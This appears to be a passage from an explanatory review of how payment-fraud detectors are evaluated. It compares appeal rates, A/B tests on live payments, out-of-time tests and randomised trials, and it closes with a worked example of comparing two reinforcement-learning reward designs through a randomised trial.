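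Precision here partly measures agreement between two detectors, because a merchant counted as risky if users reported harm within 30 days or if WeChat Pay's other risk system confirmed the risk. After launch, 12% of the merchants that the older model had flagged for action appealed, and 8% of those appeals succeeded, which is about one flagged merchant in a hundred. In the earlier test, though, about eight in a hundred of that model's top-ranked merchants were not confirmed as risky. Either some of those merchants were risky after all, or many wrongly flagged merchants never appeal. A low appeal rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

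At Ant International, He and colleagues tested PaySeqGen on live payments for 30 days. Recall in the riskiest 2% rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one production detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for another. The detectors identified 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, about $25 per payment. He and colleagues call this an A/B test but don't describe how they assigned payments to the two groups or give margins of error.

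PaySeqGen's controlled comparison on past records showed that copying real fraud gives much of the benefit, and that the terms for reactions to rejections matter. The live test couldn't show either, because it had no group with copied cases. But it did show that the improvement carried over to current payments, where fraudsters and customers can change their behaviour.

Tests on later records, like eBay's, fall between these two. They use the real mix of payments and show when an advantage disappears, as it did in May and June, which an experiment on one fixed dataset would not show. However, they usually compare whole systems that differ in several ways, and they can't show what would have happened if the company had decided differently.

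Randomised trials are practical at this scale. In a separate test at WeChat Pay, Li and colleagues compared two versions of a conventional fraud detector by randomly assigning users to two equal groups for three months. Starting the new version from payment-history representations learned by SeqLLM raised precision among the riskiest 0.01% of payments by 26.8 percentage points. But neither version used a reinforcement learning reward. The eBay, Amazon and Intuit studies include no randomised trial, and *SAFE-QAQ* reports how many calls its system analyses but not the outcomes of its alarms.

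A company could compare two rewards without labels for blocked payments by randomly assigning customers to two policies that differ only in the reward, then comparing total disputes and total undisputed sales in each group. Suppose the second policy reduces disputes by $5,000 and undisputed sales by $10,000. If the company earns 10% on its sales, the lost sales cost it $1,000, so the second policy is better by $4,000. The company would need to run the trial long enough for disputes to arrive and keep linked accounts in the same group, since a fraudster blocked under one policy could otherwise try again under the other.
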